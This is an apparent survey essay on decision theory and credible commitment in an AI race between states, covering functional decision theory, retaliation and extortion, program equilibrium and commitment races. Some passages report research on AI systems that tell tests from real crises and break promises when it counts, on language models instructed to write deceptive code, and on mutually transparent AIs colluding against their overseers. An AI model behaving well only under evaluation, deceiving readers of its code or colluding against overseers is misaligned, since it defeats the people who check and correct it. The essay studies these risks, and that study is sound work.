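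where *M*(*f*, *E*) is the probability of history *E* if the agent follows *f*.

Suppose a state installs the same agent at a northern and a southern base, and exactly one of them should respond to an incident. Neither agent can work out what to do without knowing what the other will do. If both choose a whole policy and break ties the same way, they can settle on "north responds, south waits".

Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer to have the agent choose policies. They leave this out of their formula for simplicity because, as far as they can tell, it matters only in problems with several agents. An arms race has several agents, so from here on the agent chooses a policy.

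### Retaliating after deterrence has failed

Carrying out a failed threat is more like paying Omega than paying the driver. The threat's benefit lies in the attacks it might have prevented, and it did not prevent this one.

Suppose an attack lowers the agent's utility by 100 and retaliating lowers it by another 50. There is a 2% chance that the rival attacks regardless of what it predicts the agent will do. Otherwise, the rival attacks only if it predicts that the agent won't retaliate, and its prediction is right 95% of the time.

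| | Policy of retaliating | Policy of not retaliating |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attack that no threat could deter | 2% | 2% |
| Chance of an attack based on a prediction | 98% × 5% = 4.9% | 98% × 95% = 93.1% |
| Total chance of attack | 6.9% | 95.1% |
| Cost if attacked | 150 | 100 |
| Expected cost | about 10.4 | 95.1 |

Once an attack has happened, a CDT agent does not retaliate, because it would lose 150 by retaliating and 100 by not retaliating. A rival that knows this will probably attack. An FDT or UDT agent compares the expected losses of the two policies, which are 10.4 for retaliating if attacked and 95.1 for not retaliating. It therefore retaliates, even though it knows that doing so gains it nothing once the attack has happened.

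The advantage disappears if retaliation is costly enough. If it costs *R*, the policy of retaliating has an expected cost of 0.069 × (100 + *R*), which is more than 95.1 once *R* is above about 1,278. If retaliation would start a war that cost the agent 10,000, the policy would cost about 697 on average, and an FDT agent would not adopt it. Even if the rival's predictions were perfect, the 2% chance of an attack that nothing could deter would make retaliating the worse policy once *R* was above 4,900. So under these theories, an agent that regards the end of civilisation as thousands of times worse than an attack should not threaten to bring it about, at least not with a 2% chance of having to do so.

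An agent that could recognise an undeterrable rival could do slightly better by retaliating only against rivals that had based their attack on a prediction, which would reduce its loss to 9.35. But rivals would then have a reason to appear undeterrable, or to become so, which can start a commitment race.

### When the rival isn't responding to the policy

This assumes that the rival's decision depends on the agent's actual policy. If the rival's prediction were right only half the time, the chance of attack would be 51% under either policy. A policy of retaliating would then cost 76.5 on average, compared with 51 for not retaliating. When retaliation costs 50, it is the better policy only if the prediction is right more than about 60% of the time. That threshold rises to about 93% if retaliation costs 1,000.

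An FDT agent would have no reason to retaliate if its policy did not influence the rival's prediction, even if retaliating would make that prediction correct. For example, the rival might expect retaliation because the agent's makers had announced it, and would still expect it if the agent secretly had a different policy.

A policy of retaliating could also provoke some rivals to attack. A comment on *Counterfactual Mugging* describes "No-mega", which gives $10,000 to agents that would have refused to pay Omega and nothing to agents that would have paid. An agent that might meet either one, with the usual coin toss if it meets Omega, should be disposed to pay only if the chance of meeting No-mega is below about 33%. In a race, No-mega's counterpart is a state so alarmed by a machine built to retaliate that it attacks to get rid of it. If such states make up more than about 38% of the possible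 rivals in the example above, and their predictions are also right 95% of the time, retaliating becomes the worse policy.

An agent's policy depends heavily on which rivals it expects to face. An FDT agent with mistaken expectations could carry out a disastrous threat even if it applied its theory perfectly.

### Refusing extortion

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an FDT agent is a poor target for extortion. In their example, a blackmailer has information that would cost both her and the agent $1,000,000 if it came out. She writes a program that will publish it unless the agent pays her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it is running, so she starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay.

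A CDT agent pays when the letter arrives, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer can predict this, so she sends the letter. An FDT agent refuses, because if its decision procedure outputs refusal, the blackmailer almost certainly won't blackmail it. It refuses even if she sends the letter by mistake.

As with retaliation, whether an FDT agent refuses blackmail depends on the numbers. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of agents that would refuse, refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so the agent refuses. If her error rate is above 0.1%, refusing costs more than paying, and the agent pays. FDT therefore does not tell agents to refuse every threat.

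The blackmailer and the driver in the desert each want $1,000 from someone who stands to lose $1,000,000, yet an FDT agent pays the driver and refuses the blackmailer. It does so because a driver who expects a refusal will leave the agent to die, while a blackmailer who expects one will leave it alone.

This test is hard to apply to rival states. Suppose one state says, "Stop your AGI project or we will sabotage it." If it makes the threat only because it expects the other to give in, a reputation for refusing would prevent the threat. If it fears being dominated and would sabotage the project even if it expected a refusal, refusing only makes sabotage more likely. Both kinds of state would use the same words, and a bluffing state would try to look frightened. The target also has a reason to regard every demand as extortion, since that would justify continuing the race.

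With the numbers in the hitchhiker story, an FDT agent would pay any fixed price up to about $989,900, so a driver who knew this could ask for nearly that much. The agent would do better with a policy of refusing excessive prices if drivers could predict the policy and would lower their prices in response. But whether they would do so depends on how they set prices, and they may have policies too. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the issue by fixing the price at $1,000. Their examples show why an agent might refuse to be exploited but don't provide a general way to tell exploitation from a hard bargain.

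### The Bomb case

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) describes a case where acting on the best policy looks absurd. An agent alone in the universe has to take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death if it takes that box. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in the left box only if it predicted that the agent would take the right box. The predictor is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. In a note, the predictor told the agent that it had predicted "right" and put the bomb in the left box.

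An FDT agent takes the left box. Before the prediction, a policy of taking it carried a one in a trillion trillion chance of death, while a policy of taking the right box was sure to cost $100. The first policy is better unless dying is worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars. MacAskill objects that the agent can see the bomb. FDT violates his proposed principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, which requires an agent that is certain what each option will bring to choose the best one.

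Demski replies that an agent with this policy will almost never encounter the bomb. He compares it to a gambler who accepts a bet at extremely favourable odds and loses. It would be strange to call the bet irrational just because the gambler lost. He adds that a decision problem should specify how agents get into it, since the quality of a policy depends on all the situations it might lead to.

The gambler comparison defends the policy better than the act, because a gambler who has lost can't take the bet back, while the agent in front of the bomb can still pay $100 and live. Demski would answer that an agent disposed to pay would almost always find a bomb and lose the $100. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether this unlucky agent has a reason to die for the sake of cases that did not happen.

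Another commenter says the story leaves unclear whether the simulated agent also saw a bomb. If it did, an agent looking at a bomb can't be sure whether it is the real agent or the simulation. A selfish person might reason that the choice matters only if they are real, and take the right box. UDT can't represent that kind of selfishness, because a UDT agent values whole histories of the world and gives no special weight to the copy that is "me". The commenter thinks this may be a defect in a theory for people but not in one for AI systems, because designers don't need to make AI systems selfish.

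An agent that threatens retaliation is in a similar position to the agent in the bomb case, but much more often, so its case is harder to dismiss as a curiosity. In the example above, a rival attacks it 6.9% of the time, and it then has to choose the option it knows to be worse. Anyone who thinks the agent in the bomb case should take the right box has a reason to think an agent should also hold back after an attack.

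### Good choices or good commitments?

MacAskill suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares are answering a different question from other decision theorists. CDT is a standard for judging acts. Much of the case for FDT is that agents who follow it tend to end up better off. That is a reason to become such an agent, but it doesn't by itself show that each of the agent's acts is rational.

The disagreement also arises in Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts $1,000,000 in one box only if it expects the agent to leave a second box, which contains $1,000. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz considers a version where the agent can see that both boxes are full. He holds that it is rational to take both because this guarantees $1,000 more. He accepts that most people who would take both leave with only $1,000, while almost all of those who take one, irrationally in his view, get $1,000,000. Yudkowsky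 and Soares think a theory of rationality should not leave its followers poorer in this way. They also argue that if it is rational to precommit to something, it should be rational to behave predictably as if one had precommitted.

MacAskill would use CDT to assess both acts and characters. He can then say that a person benefits from being the sort who keeps promises, because others can often recognise such people, even though keeping a particular promise may be irrational. On this view, FDT is best understood as a theory of which commitments to make. In a similar exchange, a reader of *Precommitments* objected that FDT solves the hitchhiker's problem without any precommitment in the usual sense, and the author replied that it does so by giving an agent more power to precommit.

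The two approaches can lead to different behaviour, so the difference can matter even to a rival that only wants to know whether an AI will retaliate. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, a CDT agent would want to change its decision procedure for future problems but keep using CDT in problems that had already begun. Suppose a rival copies an AI's program in March and uses it to predict what the AI will do. If the AI is a CDT agent and adopts a policy of retaliation in April, the policy can't affect the March prediction, so the AI has no reason to apply it to that rival. An FDT agent would still apply the policy if it regarded the March prediction as a prediction of the same procedure.

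David Gauthier made an earlier case for following through in *Morals by Agreement*, arguing that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is also rational to act on it. The hitchhiker does better by being disposed to keep agreements, so on this view it is rational to pay on reaching the city.

Parfit gave a well-known reply in which a robber threatens to hurt a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug may be the most rational thing he can do, but what he does under its influence is still irrational. MacAskill likewise says that a disposition that is rational to have can lead to irrational acts.

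Gauthier later changed his view about threats. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), which Yudkowsky and Soares cite for ideas similar to theirs, he argued that it is rational for an agent to carry out a plan only if it expects to do better by continuing than it would have done by never adopting the plan. The hitchhiker passes this test, since paying $1,000 is much better than dying in the desert. The retaliating agent fails because retaliation after an attack would leave it with a loss of 150, whereas without the policy it would have expected to lose 95.1.

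Gauthier's revised test therefore supports keeping promises but not carrying out failed threats. Many people would find that attractive in an AI system, but a rival who knew the agent reasoned this way would have little reason to fear its threats. An FDT agent does not distinguish between promises and threats in this way, because it judges both kinds of policy from the point before anyone has acted.

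### What counts as the same decision procedure?

An FDT agent has to know which things depend on its decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares say working this out may be the largest open problem for their theory. When the agent imagines choosing differently, it has to imagine a fixed procedure giving an output that the procedure does not give, which is logically impossible. Nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason about such cases.

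MacAskill argues that there may be no fact of the matter about whether a predictor is running the agent's algorithm, because the answer may depend on how someone interprets the predictor. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one would not. The two calculators are running the same algorithm if the sign means "positive" in that country and different algorithms if it means "negative", even though the foreign calculator is physically the same in both cases.

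Demski accepts that this is a serious difficulty but doubts that other theories avoid it. A CDT agent also needs a model of what causes what, and defenders of CDT usually take that model as given. Demski also thinks that answering other questions, such as whether an organism is suffering, requires facts about which computations are running. This is a fair defence of FDT as a research project, but it is less helpful for predicting what an FDT agent will do.

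The problem matters because real predictors seldom run a copy of the agent they predict. MacAskill gives the example of a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and the English tend to take both. This predictor could do better than chance without modelling anyone's reasoning. An FDT agent would probably treat the correlation as merely statistical and take both boxes, as a CDT agent would. Demski is willing to accept this in some cases, but suggests that in others the correlation has a deeper source. For instance, some Scots might choose as they do because they all read the same fairy tale as children. An agent among them might then reasonably suppose that the others' choices would vary with its own, though perhaps the group would be too small to change the prediction.

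MacAskill also finds it implausible that the right choice could reverse because of a tiny change in the predictor, one just large enough to turn it from a crude physical process into something that models the agent. Demski replies that any theory based on expected value has sharp thresholds. An option worth 0.999 ranks below one worth 1, and a small change can reverse that ranking too.

In an AI race, a rival that had stolen an AI's program and run it thousands of times in simulated crises would be close to the ideal predictor. An intelligence analyst who expected the AI to retaliate because its makers were American, or because they had kept their word before, would be more like the predictor with the theory about Scots. Even if both predictions were equally accurate, an FDT agent might carry out its threat against a rival that had simulated it but not against one that relied on the analyst.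 A rival therefore could not safely infer what the agent would do just from knowing that it used FDT.

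## How could a rival check that an AI will follow through?

A rival could read an AI's program, test how the AI behaves, or rely on an outside device that forces the AI to follow through. Reading works well for short programs but badly for the large neural networks that developers build today. Tests can miss what a network would do in a real crisis.

Checking matters because an AI's disposition to keep commitments, like a steering wheel thrown away unseen, deters or reassures nobody who can't detect it.

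### How clearly a rival has to see

In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier's translucent people fall between transparent agents, whose dispositions others can be certain of, and opaque agents, whose dispositions others can't see at all.

How much translucency is enough depends on the payoffs. Suppose agents meet in pairs to play the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier (3 each for stopping, 2 each for racing, 4 and 1 if only one races). Keepers stop if they think the other agent is a keeper, and cheats always race. Let *r* be the share of keepers, *p* the chance that two keepers recognise each other, and *q* the chance that a keeper mistakes a cheat for a keeper. On average, a keeper gets 2 + *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* and a cheat gets 2 + 2*rq*. Keepers do better if

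*p*/*q* > 1 + 1/*r*.

If half of the agents are keepers, they do better than cheats only if they are more than three times as likely to recognise each other (*p*) as to fall for a cheat (*q*). With *p* at 80% and *q* at 20%, a keeper gets 2.3 and a cheat gets 2.2. If *q* rises to 30%, the keeper gets 2.25 and the cheat gets 2.3. If only a tenth of the agents are keepers, *p* has to be more than 11 times *q* for keepers to do better.

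When keepers are opaque, *p* and *q* are equal, so keepers always do worse than cheats. A developer therefore has little reason to build a trustworthy AI unless rivals can tell it from an untrustworthy one. Cheats will also try to look like keepers, and in a race with a handful of players who may meet only once, nobody can learn from experience how often the cheats succeed.

### Ways for AI systems to commit

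Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, surveys how advanced AI systems might make their commitments believable to one another. Ideally, a mechanism would work for many kinds of commitment and many AI designs, and the gains from the deals it made possible would outweigh the resources it required. None of the surveyed mechanisms clearly meets all three criteria.

| Mechanism | What it requires | How it could fail |
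|---|---|---|
| Transparent design | AIs whose workings others can understand | An AI could set a hidden plan in motion before it opened itself to inspection |
| Central arbitrator | A far more capable system that checks the others' intentions | It could cost more than the deals are worth, or still misjudge |
| Network of trust | Go-betweens that both sides can judge | Rivals may have no such link |
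| Automatic device | A trigger and response simple enough for outsiders to understand | It can't handle complicated deals, and might go off by mistake |
| Delegation | An agent whose own goals favour following through | The delegate may be as hard to read as whoever appointed it |
| Reputation | Future dealings and a visible record | An agent could behave well until the stakes were high enough |
| Values or decision theory | An agent that chooses to keep its commitments | Others still need evidence that it is such an agent |

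The arbitrator would only verify commitments, leaving punishment to others. Several AIs could build it together and watch each other to make sure nobody biased it. Leskelä is unsure how much more intelligent it would have to be than the AIs it checks. People have far more neurons than a nematode worm, which has 302, yet researchers still can't explain most of what the worm's nervous system does.

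A network of trust could make verification easier. If A understands B because they share components, and B understands C because they have a long history together, A and C can verify an agreement through B. Two rival states might use a third country's AI as B, but it would need to have no stake in who won the race.

Leskelä also suggests that promises may be easier to verify than threats. Both sides gain from a believable promise, so both have a reason to help verify it. The target of a threat would rather not spend resources helping to make the threat credible. Simple automatic devices are an exception, because the target can understand them without much help. A frightened state might also investigate a threat on its own initiative, since ignoring a real one could be disastrous.

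### Programs that read each other

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the clearest theory of transparent commitment, called program equilibrium, in 2004. Each player submits a computer program that takes the text of the other player's program as input and then chooses for the player whether to stop or race. The programs are in equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

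Suppose A submits a program called CliqueBot, which stops if the other program is identical to itself and races otherwise. B has these options:

- If B also submits CliqueBot, each program finds a match and stops. B gets 3.
- If B submits a program that always races, A's program finds a difference and races too. B gets 2.
- If B submits any other program that stops, A's program still finds a difference and races. B gets 1.

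B does best by submitting CliqueBot, and so does A. Both stop, even though they play only once and no court can enforce a contract. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, B could switch to racing while A still stopped. Here the switch would show up in B's program, and A's program would respond to it. This works only if the programs the players exchange are the ones that run.

Two programs that always race are also in equilibrium. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any outcome the players could reach by choosing independently, provided each player gets at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In Chicken, this includes the outcome where one side races and the other gives way, so readable programs allow cooperation but don't guarantee it.

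CliqueBot is also brittle. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) points out that two such programs will race against each other if one is in C++ and the other in Python. Even a slight difference in wording is enough, so an American and a Chinese developer would have to agree on every character.

### Replacing the identity test

A program could instead look for a proof of how the other program will behave. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) analyses one such program called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". DupocBot searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will stop when facing it. It stops if it finds one and races if it doesn't. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can race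 while DupocBot stops.

Two DupocBots are harder to predict, because each stops only if it can prove that the other will. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a proof system that can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true" can also prove *P*. Let *P* be the statement that both programs stop. If *P* were provable, each program would find the proof and stop, which would make *P* true. The system can prove this implication, so it can also prove *P*, and both programs find that proof and stop. Critch extended the theorem to programs that can search only for proofs up to a certain length, and the argument works if that limit is high enough.

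CupodBot does the reverse of DupocBot, stopping unless it can prove that the other program will race. Two CupodBots both race, by the same argument from Löb's theorem, even though each stops by default. Duclaux and colleagues also showed that when CupodBot meets DupocBot, CupodBot stops and DupocBot races. Swapping "stop" and "race" throughout turns either program into the other, and their proof system treats the two actions symmetrically, so the programs must do opposite things. DupocBot never stops for an opponent that races, so DupocBot must be the one that races.

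Caspar Oesterheld proposed a design in 2019 that needs no proofs. His ε-grounded FairBot stops with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies its choice. When two of them meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one stops without simulating, and the rest copy it. With ε at 5%, this takes 20 runs on average. An opponent that always races gets 2.1 on average, while one that always stops gets 3.

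*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) shows that this stops working with three players. Each program has to simulate two others, so with ε at 5% each simulation starts 1.9 more on average, and the simulations can multiply forever. Choosing one opponent at random to simulate doesn't always help. If A sees B race in a simulation, A can't tell whether B is cheating or punishing C. The paper solves this by giving all the programs the same stream of random numbers, which limits how deep the simulations go. Without a shared stream, programs that rely on simulation can't sustain every outcome that Tennenholtz's can.

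Rivals wouldn't have to agree on a design. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) proves that an ε-grounded FairBot and a proof-based program can also stop together in equilibrium.

### What a neural network's code reveals

A neural network's source code mostly describes how to combine billions of numbers, called weights, that the developer set by training. The network's behaviour depends on these weights. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that another network can't simply read them because there are too many, and because rearranging a network's hidden units changes the list of weights without changing what the network does. If two networks each took the other's weights as input, each would also have to be big enough to process the other.

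Cooper and colleagues think it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large network. Researchers are developing ways to interpret what happens inside these networks, but Leskelä cautions that an inspector who can interpret an AI's decisions may still be unable to predict what it will do in a particular negotiation. This is especially true if the AI is more capable than the inspector and has something to hide. Building an AI from separate, simpler modules might help, but the AI could still use a trustworthy-looking module for something underhanded.

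Simulation seems more promising, because a rival can run a network without understanding it. The rival could test a copy in thousands of simulated crises and count how often it followed through. But the developer would have to either hand over the weights, which may be its most valuable asset, or let the rival run tests at a jointly controlled site.

The AI must also be unable to tell a test from a real crisis. Otherwise it could keep every promise in tests and break its promises in the crisis. Developers already worry about models that notice when someone is evaluating them. Duclaux and colleagues prove a general version of this point. If each player can change what its program does in the real encounter without changing anything the other player observes, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means that both race.

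Imperfect tests can still be useful, because the FDT developer in the previous section keeps its promise if the rival predicts correctly more than two thirds of the time.

Duclaux and colleagues also simulated partial transparency, using eight short programs that each received a signal about which of the eight it was facing. Transparency ran from 0, where the signal revealed nothing, to 1, where it identified the opponent exactly. A program stopped only if it was confident enough that its opponent was one it would stop for. When programs required 80% confidence and the signals were based on behaviour, full cooperation was impossible at a transparency of 0.47 and became an equilibrium at 0.48. When they required 50%, the threshold was 0.14. When they required certainty, full transparency was necessary.

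These thresholds would not carry over to real AI systems. The programs knew all eight possible opponents in advance, whereas a rival state's AI could be almost anything. Some of the outcomes also depend on an unproven assumption about the length of certain proofs. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still supports full cooperation, but there is no single threshold. Duclaux and colleagues also warn that AI systems that can read each other might collude against the people overseeing them.

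### Checking which model is running

Even if a rival has examined a model and trusts it, the developer might put a different one in charge. A cryptographic hash function can solve part of this problem by turning the model's file into a short fingerprint, which changes if even one weight changes. If the developer publishes the fingerprint of the model that inspectors examined, the inspectors can later confirm that a file is the same model, but not that the developer is using it.

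Some chips can sign a statement of what software they have loaded, using a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The rival has to trust the manufacturer, which could be difficult for China if the manufacturer is American. A developer could also use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a particular answer came from the model whose fingerprint it published, without revealing the weights. For a large model, this takes far more computation than producing the answer. Neither method can rule out a second model in another building.

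Cryptography can enforce some commitments as well as verify them. A smart contract is a program that runs on a shared ledger no single party controls. Two developers could each lock up a deposit in one and lose it if they broke an agreement to pause. But the contract can't detect what happens inside a data centre, so somebody would have to report the breach, and the two sides might not trust the same reporter. The deposit would also have to exceed what a developer could gain by cheating, and if AGI brings a decisive lead, there may be no deposit large enough.

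Two states could also encrypt a finished model so that running it required a key from each. Neither would then have to trust the other's intentions for that file, but both would still have to trust that nobody had kept an unencrypted copy, and either could train another model. Methods like these suit narrow promises about money or particular files. A threat to retaliate is harder to enforce because a machine has to act in the physical world and its owner may be able to disconnect it.

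### Experiments with language models

Language models can read and write short programs, so researchers have begun using them to test program equilibrium. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first checked whether models understand such programs. They asked models to predict whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, answering 88% correctly when comments and informative class names were removed and 84% when all names in the code were replaced with meaningless strings. That is impressive, but in the second test the model still erred on about one program in six, and these programs are far simpler than an AI system.

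The researchers' main experiment used the Chinese model Kimi K2. Two copies each wrote a program to play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each program could read the other's code. The researchers told some copies to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and others to deceive where it helped. After each game, the copies saw the results and the opponent's code, and could rewrite their own programs. Each run had ten of these cycles, and each pairing had ten runs. The researchers also tried a game in which players collect coins on a grid and can hurt each other by taking coins of the wrong colour.

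Copies told to deceive sometimes wrote code that seemed intended to mislead a reader, but they didn't do much better than their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated a population in which successful types spread. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either the honest or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mix. In the coin game, copies that simply maximised their score always took over.

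This is only weak evidence that readable code makes cooperation possible. Players of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can cooperate by copying each other's last move, without reading any code. The programs read code most in the first cycle and much less afterwards, and those for the Prisoner's Dilemma became simpler over time. The code also committed Kimi K2 only until the next rewrite, and an opponent could not tell from it what the model would write then.

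Lin and colleagues had o4-mini write programs in response to a partner's code. The model quickly found the best joint outcome in three simple games, but its results were unstable in a harder game about gathering food on a grid. The experiment shows that a model can use a partner's code to coordinate. It doesn't show what a model would do if it could gain by cheating, because the two players had the same interests in every game.

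*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested binding commitments, but did not have models read each other's programs. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, played four games in which each player gains by not cooperating while others do. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points. When the models played once with no way to commit, their average payoff was 7% on a scale from 0% (the payoff if nobody cooperates) to 100% (the payoff if everybody does).

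The payoff rose to about 70% when players could hand their decision to a mediator whose full plan was public. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a mediator might stop on behalf of both players if both delegate, and race on behalf of a player that delegates alone. A player then never does worse by delegating than by choosing to race, much as with CliqueBot. The payoff reached 80% with contracts that made players pay each other for particular actions. It was 59% when players repeated the game with the same partner, but only 23% to 32% when they could see a new partner's record.

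Most of these models therefore used commitments well once they had them, even though each played only for its own points. But the experimenters guaranteed that every mediator would follow its published plan and that every player would hand over what it owed. Rival states would have to create that guarantee themselves.

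## What goes wrong when every side can commit?

If every side can commit, rivals may bind themselves to conflicting demands and then have to carry out the threats behind them. Making commitments easier to verify would not prevent this and might encourage it. Macé and colleagues point out in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* that if AI systems can verify each other's decision procedures, aggressive commitments may become more credible and so more attractive. The same ability would help them verify cooperative commitments.

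### Why it pays to commit early

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo describes the danger in *The Commitment Races problem*. He considers agents that choose purely by the expected consequences of their actions, regardless of how their options came about. He calls these agents cowards because they give in when a rival has left them no better option, and bullies because they threaten others whenever they expect them to give in without retaliating.

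When two agents that can commit meet, the one that commits first has a large advantage, because the other will adapt to its commitment. For example, the first driver to throw away the steering wheel wins at Chicken. An agent can protect itself by committing never to give in to threats, but it has to do so before the threat arrives. Even an agent that does not aim to coerce others therefore has a reason to commit quickly.

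Concern for reputation often prevents this kind of behaviour. A child who cares only about consequences will still refuse to hand over lunch money if doing so would invite more bullying. But reputation matters less when a single encounter could decide everything, as it might in an AGI race.

Whether an agent commits "first", in Kokotajlo's sense, depends on how much it knows about the others when it commits, not on clock time. An agent that commits on Friday without knowing what its rival did on Monday is as free of the rival's influence as if it had committed before Monday. But an agent can also learn about a rival just by thinking, for instance by working out what the rival is likely to demand. So an agent that wants to stay free of influence has a reason to commit before it has thought very hard.

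The agents would all do better if they took the time to learn about the world and each other, but each gains by committing a little sooner than the rest. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger share of a growing pot or pass it on. Both benefit from a long series of passes, but each wants to take the larger share just before the other does. As a result, an agent may commit while it is still confused about bargaining, and two agents may commit without knowing about each other's commitments and be unable to back down when they find out.

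One objection is that threats and ruinous fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo replies that an AGI could make a lifelong commitment by changing its own code, which no person can do. Others might also find its threats easier to believe and harder to punish. He doesn't claim disaster is likely, and says he isn't certain the problem is big.

### Two standards of fairness

Agents can end up in this position without being greedy. Kokotajlo imagines two AGIs that each decide early on to punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution instead. When they meet many years later, their commitments lock them into all-out war.

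Both standards are reasonable. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units of computing power. A can use all of it, but B can use only 50 units. The Nash solution gives each side 50 units. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 units and B about 33, because A could have gained twice as much as B.

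If A has adopted Kalai-Smorodinsky and B has adopted Nash, A asks for 67 units and B asks for 50. Each thinks the other is trying to take 17 units too many, and each has committed to punishing that. Either standard would have prevented this conflict if both had adopted it.

### Demanding 60% each

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between powerful AI systems, gives a simpler example in a research agenda from April 2026. Two AIs are negotiating over a resource, and each can lock a successor into demanding 60% of it. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either sees that the other has.

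Suppose two AIs split a resource equally if both wait. If only one locks in a demand for 60%, the other accepts 40%. If both lock in that demand, they fight, and each ends up with the equivalent of 10%.

| | B waits | B locks in 60% |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| **A locks in 60%** | 60, 40 | 10, 10 |

These payoffs make the game a version of Chicken. If A thinks B will lock in its demand with probability *q*, locking in is worth 60 − 50*q* to A and waiting is worth 50 − 10*q*, so A locks in if *q* is below 25%. In one equilibrium, each AI locks in a quarter of the time. They then fight one time in 16, and each gets 47.5 on average, less than if neither had been able to commit.

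Faster verification would help if the AIs chose when to commit independently. Suppose each plans to lock in its demand at a random time in the next ten days, unless it sees that the other already has. If verification takes a day, they have a 19% chance of clashing, and if it takes an hour, the chance is below 1%. But the pressure to commit early pushes both to act near the start. If both act on the first day and verification takes a day, they are certain to clash.

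An AI could also commit to demanding 60% but withdraw the demand if it discovers an incompatible one. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that this may not solve the problem. If B knows that A will withdraw, B can safely make a high demand and stick to it. A can foresee this, so it has a reason to make its own commitment unconditional too.

### Why updatelessness doesn't remove the problem

An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it observed anything, so a rival can't pressure it by revealing a commitment that it has a policy of ignoring. But that policy depends on the agent's initial beliefs. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making a set of commitments all at once, and thinks agents would have strong reasons to do it as soon as possible.

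Suppose two updateless AIs face the choice in the table above, and each starts out 90% sure that the other will wait. Each expects 55 from locking in a demand for 60% and 49 from waiting, so both lock in their demands and get 10. Both applied their theory correctly, but they started with the wrong beliefs and made a policy of not revising them.

Martín Soto, who has worked on updateless reasoning with Demski, sees this as a fundamental trade-off between learning and strategic firmness. An agent that lets its actions depend on what it learns can respond well to the world, but others can steer it by choosing what it learns. In a game of chicken, a driver who waits to see what his rival does, and swerves if necessary, never crashes, but a rival who knows this will drive straight at him. A driver who commits to driving straight whatever his rival does can't be exploited this way, but he will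 crash if the rival has made the same commitment.

Soto argues that an agent can't avoid a rival's influence by learning everything and then deciding which information to use. That decision would itself depend on all the information, so the rival could influence it at that stage. If the decision didn't depend on the information, the agent would be back to ignoring it.

The trade-off extends to facts that an agent could work out by reasoning alone. Soto replaces the coin in Counterfactual Mugging with the question of whether the trillionth digit of pi is even. An agent that expects to face this bet has a reason not to calculate the digit, since it might then refuse to pay. But it also has good reasons to learn mathematics, and it can't tell in advance which facts will help it and which will weaken its position.

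Yudkowsky replies that a rational agent should never need to fear information. On his account, an updateless agent responds to what it learns as its earlier self would have wanted. If the best policy was to ignore a certain threat, the agent can hear the threat and still ignore it. The knowledge could hurt the agent only if somebody set out to punish it for knowing, and anyone who did so would lose by it. Another participant suggests that designers could build agents this way, since an agent can always do what it would have done without the information.

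Soto agrees that an updateless agent can learn and act on what it learns. But he worries that it has to decide in advance which information should affect its actions, and that it may decide badly. Two agents with different starting beliefs could still choose policies that clash. His concern seems right. In reply, Yudkowsky explains why information won't hurt an agent that already has a good policy, but not how an agent that knows little about its rivals would find one.

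Greater intelligence might not be enough either. Becoming more capable helps a system beat people at Go, but not copies of itself. Soto thinks bargaining may be similar, because agents that get better at cooperating also get better at finding ways to take a little more. He still expects many practical improvements to be possible, and thinks the trade-off may matter little for the agents that actually exist.

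### Would a rational agent give in?

Yudkowsky also argues that commitment races happen only among agents that respond foolishly to a rival that appears committed. Suppose two agents can divide $10 if they agree, and get nothing otherwise. One insists on $6, while the other thinks $5 each would be fair. Kokotajlo's cowardly agent would accept the remaining $4. Yudkowsky would accept it with a probability slightly below five sixths, so that demanding $6 earns less on average than demanding $5. If he accepted 82% of the time, for example, the demand for $6 would earn $4.92 on average. He would accept a demand for $9 slightly less than five times in nine.

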